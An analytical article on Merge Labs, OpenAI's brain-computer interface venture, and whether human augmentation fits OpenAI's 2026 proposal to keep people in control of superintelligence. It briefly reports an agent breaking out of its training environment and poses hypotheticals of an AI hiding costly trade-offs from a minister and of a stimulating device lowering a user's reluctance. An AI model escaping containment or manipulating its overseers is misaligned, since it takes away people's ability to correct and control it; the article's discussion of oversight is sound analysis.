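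These are good experiments, but their bandwidth is far from high. A choice among eight directions carries three bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each choice took the monkeys several seconds, so even a perfect decoder would have delivered about one bit per second or less, which is less than a slow typist produces. Covering more of the brain might raise the rate, but the blood's response would still be delayed, which is why the reporter proteins matter so much.

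Forest Neurotech has also been running a safety trial in Britain, according to BCI Intel, an anonymous website that tracks the industry. The site lists a March 2025 start and a planned total of 30 patients. A good result would show that people can tolerate the hardware, which Merge would need to know, but it would reveal little about how much the device can read.

The clearest advance of 2026 on the skull problem came from a competitor, Aleph. In June it published what it calls the most detailed ultrasound image anyone has made of blood vessels in a living human brain through an intact skull. The image shows where the vessels are, but not which neurons were active or what the person was thinking. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that another startup, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound and without surgery. That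 is about a twentieth of what Merge raised.

Merge still needs an ultrasound device that is both compact and powerful enough, a protein that quickly and safely signals when human neurons fire, and a way to deliver the protein's gene across the brain. To reach healthy customers, it will also have to get a clear signal through bone. Blania says this will probably take many years. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'* reports that the journal Nature considered the technology decades away.

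### The competition already works

Unlike Merge, Neuralink has already put its device in people's brains. The implant has about a thousand electrodes, and the company plans to place implants in several parts of the brain to reach more functions. Merge argues that ultrasound with reporter proteins would do this faster and with less damage. The two companies' goals are more alike than their methods. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 partly to keep humanity from becoming obsolete, and he has long argued that people are held back by how slowly they can output information, usually by typing with two thumbs on a phone. Altman invested in Neuralink before helping to start Merge.

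Other groups have raised the standard that Merge must meet. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave an implant to a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Over two years of independent daily use, it turned his attempts to speak into words with 99 percent accuracy, and he works full time. Decoding from outside the skull is much less accurate. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Meta's scientists used magnetic scans to decode memorised sentences as healthy volunteers typed them, and got 29 percent of the characters wrong on average. That is far better than earlier methods of the kind, but still less accurate than the keyboards the volunteers were using.

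OpenAI expects AI to help here by working out what people intend from "limited and noisy signals". It probably will, because a language model has learned which words usually follow which and can use that to repair a garbled sentence. But the weaker the brain signal, the more of the sentence the model has to predict, and a fluent prediction may be hard to tell from what the person meant.

### Do people need more bandwidth?

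Merge's case for augmentation rests on bandwidth. Shapiro told Bloomberg that a direct, faster link to the brain should let people do things that today's interfaces make difficult. Merge said it was too early to name those things.

Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a reason to doubt that there are many. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Tasks that depend mostly on thought have similar rates, so finger speed does not seem to be the limit. For example, the order of a shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits, and the best memory athletes learn it in around 13 seconds, or about 17 bits per second.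 The senses, meanwhile, take in something like a billion bits per second. They conclude that a brain implant would also carry its owner's thoughts at roughly 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would serve Musk just as well.

Existing implants are close to that figure. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Noland Arbaugh, its first patient, had reached 8 bits per second in a test of cursor control. The test doesn't measure quite the same thing as the typing estimate, but it suggests that a thousand electrodes in one region are nearly enough for deliberate commands. If so, reading a thousand times more neurons would not let someone issue commands a thousand times faster, and Merge's best selling point over Neuralink is gentler hardware.

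Bostrom had raised a related objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that healthy people can get most of the benefits of a brain implant from devices outside the body, with none of the surgical risk. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, so there is enough capacity for incoming data. Making sense of the data is the slow part, and a student who can't follow a proof would gain nothing from receiving it faster.

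The founders answer that commands are only a small part of what a brain does. Norman calls the brain "the everything interface", because all of a person's perception passes through it, and argues that a BCI must engage with all of that experience. Blania wants a device that makes people more imaginative and helps them understand more. Their argument has some merit, since an architect might picture a staircase in an instant and then spend an hour drawing it. Scientists can already use MRI scans to reconstruct rough versions of images people are looking at. Zheng and Meister count what people do, or can show that they have learned, so much of what an architect pictures may never appear in their figures.

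But it isn't clear how much detail the imagined staircase contains. When people start to draw, they often find that they hadn't decided how many steps there were or where the landing went. Making those decisions is part of designing the staircase, so a scanner couldn't read them from the architect's brain beforehand. A device that reads moods and half-formed images would also collect much that its user never chose to express. That could help a psychiatrist treat depression, which is close to what Forest Neurotech has studied, but it is a different benefit from letting people say what they mean more quickly.

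Norman says that restoring lost abilities and adding new ones "live on a continuum", since the same technology can do both. That may be true of the hardware, but people who have lost abilities stand to gain far more. A healthy person starts at about ten bits per second, while someone who cannot move or speak may go from almost nothing to several, which can let them converse and work again.

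## How merging fits OpenAI's position that people must stay in control

When OpenAI announced its investment in Merge Labs, it argued that technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and predicted that BCIs would let anyone interact seamlessly with AI. It didn't present the company mainly as a way to help people with disabilities. OpenAI didn't discuss who would control the AI in the announcement, but its leaders talked about that question more and more during the rest of 2026.

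### What OpenAI's leaders have said

Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever first set out their position in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), long before Merge Labs existed. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. An international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would audit the most powerful projects. They thought that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and that even a global surveillance regime might fail. That view is close to the fatalism of Altman's 2017 essay, but by 2023 he had a proposal for what countries should coordinate on.

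Altman's main worry in April 2026 was that a few people would hold all the power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way. He preferred the second, and wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. He added that OpenAI might one day have to give up some of its users' empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. His line about building tools to elevate people, not entities to replace them, followed in May.

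Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in June in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that powerful systems must stay "subject to human control", that automating everything would be dangerous, and that an international organisation should be able to slow AI development when necessary. They expected people to keep one job for the long term, "deciding what is worth doing". Neither the April document nor the June one mentions BCIs.

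By the autumn Altman was talking less about which people would be in control and more about whether people would be in control at all. In August he had told the podcaster David Senra that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In September he told the UN Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. In early November he posted on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* reports both statements. Two weeks later he told the New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and that it could happen by accident or on purpose. He and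 Brockman agreed on this but differed over the risks and remedies, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

### The dispute with Anthropic

Altman's X post also rejected a future much like the one described by people at a competitor, Anthropic, the AI company led by Dario Amodei. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They usually compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Amodei has said that society will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they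 think makes sense to reward in humans. Mills notes that the rival leaders had not named Anthropic in their criticism.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its models not to undermine oversight. Newsweek reported that Amodei later called it absurd to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. The two sides may be closer than they sound. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up the steering but can still choose the destination, and a city can still ban the cars. The dispute is hardest to resolve over decisions that nobody could reverse, and Altman hasn't said which decisions he would refuse to delegate.

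Dean Ball, who defended the merge in 2024 and is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety. Elon Musk, who also appears in Mills's report, repeated his prediction that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", but he has also backed technology that would amplify the brain so that people keep an advantage. Musk has openly made the argument one might expect from Altman, that people need brain interfaces to stay ahead of AI.

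### The proposal of 30 November

The most detailed statement of OpenAI's position is *People must remain in control of the future*, a blog post that Altman and Brockman signed together with the company. It opens with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment", which they give as their reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it, and they want every leading lab to make the same commitment.

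They propose two principles. First, labs should agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Second, a lab should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it goes beyond each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

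The first principle limits the gap between AI and people, while the 2023 idea was a yearly cap on growth. Under a yearly cap, a lab could still reach any level of capability eventually. A limit on the gap could stop AI progress altogether if people's abilities stayed where they are and safety methods didn't improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the proposal's reason for wanting this limit even if alignment succeeds: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

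They suggest measuring AI progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is four. For a real model, whose probabilities vary from word to word, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean. A perfect predictor would score one, so lower is better. A week earlier, Pachocki (2026) had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from training ever better predictors, and that developers could use perplexity to compare their models and agree on safety standards. He also published some of OpenAI's scores.

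Faisal notes that Pachocki concedes that the perplexity scores are hard to compare across labs and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step before it answers. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only the AI, while limiting the gap between AI and people requires measuring both on the same scale. Language models already predict the next word better than humans do, so comparing perplexity scores would put humans behind from the start without showing whether they could still supervise AI.

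The post also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. It doesn't propose a role for governments either, although Altman wanted international inspectors in 2023 and an international organisation as recently as June. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education technologist, concluded that the post was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*).

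He is right that no limit exists yet, and a limit that labs can raise whenever they feel confident may never stop anyone. But the second principle could still constrain a lab. If a lab's models had become too opaque to monitor, it would fail the first test, provided that someone else judged the result. OpenAI has also shown that it can pause. Constantin reports that in September the company halted work on its strongest models because an agent had broken out of its closed training environment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was less impressed, remarking that Altman runs one of the companies that could slow things down.

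### Which links OpenAI has drawn

A brain interface fits most obviously under the phrase about human abilities. If limits on AI can loosen as people become more capable, and Merge Labs makes people more capable, then Merge Labs would help OpenAI build smarter AI without breaking its rule that people must stay in control.

That is an inference. Altman repeated the phrase on X the same day, writing that the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow", but his post did not say what would count as growth. Faisal's account of the blog post mentions neither BCIs nor any definition. Human abilities could also grow in more ordinary ways, such as giving inspectors better software for examining AI models or training more inspectors. These would probably improve oversight more over the next few years than any device in or near the brain.

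OpenAI itself has drawn a narrower link. In its January announcement, it connected BCIs to expressing intent and interacting with AI, and quoted Merge's mission to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Agency is related to control, but a person can have plenty of agency in her own life and no say over what the most powerful AI systems do. Blania, the Merge co-founder, told Core Memory that the device was "equally important as AGI itself" because it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience. He did not claim that people would need it to stay in charge.

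### Intent, understanding and the power to refuse

A brain interface might help people control AI by giving them a faster way to say what they want, a better understanding of what the AI is doing, or the authority to refuse it. OpenAI has claimed only the first of these benefits, which matters least for control.

Suppose an energy minister uses a perfect device to tell a superhuman AI, by thought, to lower household electricity bills without causing blackouts. By lunchtime the AI has renegotiated thousands of contracts and rescheduled every power station in the country, and bills fall. It may have achieved this by putting off repairs that will matter in ten years, but the minister can't follow its work well enough to notice. She has the legal authority to cancel everything but doesn't know that she should. The device saved her roughly the ten seconds it would have taken to type the instruction.

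The minister decided what was worth doing, which is the job Altman and Pachocki reserve for people, but she has still lost control in the sense that worried Altman and Brockman in November. A better device might stream the AI's reasoning into her brain, but that wouldn't give her the understanding she lacks, because she would still have to make sense of it. A more promising idea is to copy pain, which alerts people that something is wrong before they understand what. An interface might one day give an overseer a similar jolt when an AI does something suspicious. But engineers would first have to build a detector to trigger the jolt, and connecting that detector to a red light on her desk would work nearly as well.

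In the second case, the decoder makes a mistake. A man who can't speak uses a BCI to tell an AI how to manage his savings. He thinks "don't sell", but the decoder misses the first word and the AI sells his shares. Even at 99 percent accuracy, a decoder would get about five words wrong a day for someone who produces 500. Most of those errors would be harmless, but a missing "don't" might not be.

A subtler error occurs when the decoder correctly reads a thought the person never meant to act on, such as telling their boss exactly what they think of him. With a keyboard, people have to move their fingers before anything happens, and a device that reads intentions more directly could remove that protection. Engineers can restore it by asking the user to confirm anything that is hard to undo, though each confirmation slows down a device meant to be fast. Current speech implants avoid much of the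 problem because they decode attempts to speak, which are closer to deliberate acts than to passing thoughts.

OpenAI expects AI "operating systems" to interpret what the user intends. If the same model interprets the order and then carries it out, the AI is partly deciding what it has been told to do. A mistake in the model could corrupt both the instruction and the check on it. A separate decoder, ideally from another company, would reduce this risk, as would a plain written record of each instruction that the user could read afterwards. Neither precaution depends on faster access to the brain.

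A device that can alter brain activity, as Merge's ultrasound might one day do, raises the most serious problem. Suppose the minister uses such a device for depression and it makes her calmer. She then approves a plan that would have alarmed her a year earlier. The treatment may have freed her from pointless worry, or it may have dulled a worry she needed. She may not be able to tell which, because she would be judging the device with the brain it has altered. Doctors have already seen a similar effect in some people with Parkinson's disease, who became impulsive after receiving electrodes that stimulate the brain.

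This is no reason to forbid stimulation. People accept drugs that change their moods, and a patient who has chosen a treatment that her doctor can switch off has not lost control of her life. The danger is greatest when whoever controls the device's settings has an interest in what she decides. An AI that could lower her reluctance could get her to agree to something she would otherwise have refused, without having to overrule her.

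A brain-computer interface could transmit a command to stop an AI, but it can't make anyone obey. The authority to refuse has to come from outside the device. A court can stop a company because the law allows it and officials will enforce the order, and issuing orders faster would not give the court more power. Similarly, people can refuse an AI if they have legal rights against its owner and a working switch to turn it off.

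In his 2017 essay, Altman's first examples of the merge were phones, feeds and search engines that steer the people who use them. If he was right, the merge began with people losing control to algorithms, which he now says must not happen. He could reply that the merge had started badly and he hoped it would improve, and his later description of feeds as misaligned AI supports that reading. But that would mean merging doesn't preserve human control by itself, and something else has to make it go well.

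### Whether the positions fit

The best argument for combining the two positions is that the danger comes from the gap between AI and people. Labs can keep that gap small by holding AI back or by augmenting people's abilities. If OpenAI only held AI back, it would give up cures and discoveries that a smarter system might produce. By investing in augmentation as well, it might keep the gap small and still get those benefits. On this view, Merge Labs complements the November proposal, and Altman has been consistent since 2017 in wanting people to stay close to AI.

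OpenAI's own forecast poses a difficulty for the idea that merging could keep people in control. In a spring 2026 document, quoted in an article that europe.pub reposted, the company wrote about AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". Someone with a brain interface is a human assisted by AI. If superintelligence will outperform such people too, augmentation may narrow the gap for a time but can't close it. A defender of merging could answer that supervisors don't have to match what they supervise, since ordinary shareholders sometimes remove a chief executive who knows far more about the business than they do. But those shareholders rely on auditors, published accounts and the law, none of which requires human augmentation.

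It is also unclear which people the limit refers to. Suppose a hundred thousand people have excellent devices and eight billion don't. If labs loosen the limit because the hundred thousand can keep up, AI moves further ahead of everyone else. This might be acceptable if the augmented people were public inspectors who answered to voters, as nuclear inspectors do now. It would be much worse if they were the people who could afford the device, because that would concentrate power in the way Altman warned against in April.

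A policy that let AI advance at the pace of the most augmented people would also put pressure on everyone else to follow. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors and entrepreneurs expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Human control includes the power to refuse, and such a policy would make refusing harder each year. OpenAI could avoid this by tying the limit on AI to what unaugmented people can supervise, but then Merge's devices would not loosen that limit at all.

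Merging arguably conflicts with keeping people in control. If a person works so closely with an AI that she can't think without it, it is no longer clear what "people in control" means. If a merged legislator voted to abolish the limits on AI, her colleagues could fairly ask whether she or the AI had made the decision, and she might not know herself. A company could even satisfy a rule requiring human approval by having merged people approve everything.

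One reply is that control has always been a matter of degree. We don't usually think a minister gives up her free will by relying on a clever civil servant. If she relied on a brain-computer interface instead, one could test her control by taking it away for a month and checking whether she still understood a decision she had made with it, still agreed with it and could reverse it. Passing would show that she had used the device as a tool. This is a good answer for devices like today's implants, whose users would lose speed or speech without them but keep their judgement.

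The test stops working in a deep merge, because someone who relies on the AI to think the question through can't reconsider it during her month without the AI, any more than a person could check a long proof after forgetting mathematics. If she failed, nobody could tell whether the AI had controlled her. OpenAI's position on control is therefore compatible with a BCI whose user can still judge for herself after removing it, which is the sort of device Merge might plausibly make first, but it is much harder to reconcile with the deep union that made Altman's essay interesting.

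### Whether the device would come in time

Even if augmentation could help people stay in control, it would have to arrive before the AI they needed to control. In 2023 Altman and his colleagues thought it conceivable that by 2033 AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki said OpenAI believed internally that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers. They expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress, though the 2028 date is not a date for superintelligence. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced insiders that superintelligence is imminent.

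Blania expects Merge's work to take "many years". As a rough comparison, Neuralink took more than seven years to get from its founding to its first patient. If Merge takes as long from its launch, its first patient will receive a device in 2033, when OpenAI's ten years run out. Neuralink was also improving a method that laboratories had used for decades, while Merge still has to find a way to get its proteins into a human brain. Raising the abilities of people in general would require mass use, which is a long way beyond a first patient. A simpler device that tracks blood flow could come sooner, but it would carry too little information to keep anyone's abilities close to those of a superintelligence.

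OpenAI says AI will accelerate Merge's bioengineering, neuroscience and device design, and it probably will. But the same AI would also speed up AI research, where a new idea can be tried on a computer the same day. Merge, by contrast, will have to watch its patients for years to learn whether a gene that makes foreign proteins in their neurons does any harm, and better data analysis can't shorten that wait.

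The November proposal could help by delaying superintelligence until the devices were ready, but the delays so far are much too short. Landymore reports that on the day the proposal appeared, Amodei announced that Anthropic was putting off training its next model by at least six weeks. The labs might have to wait a decade or more for Merge's devices, and under OpenAI's own principles they could proceed sooner if safety methods improved enough.

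A late device would still serve Blania's purposes, because people could enjoy a richer imagination in 2045 as much as in 2030. But if superintelligence comes first, people will have to stay in control of it without the device until the device is ready.
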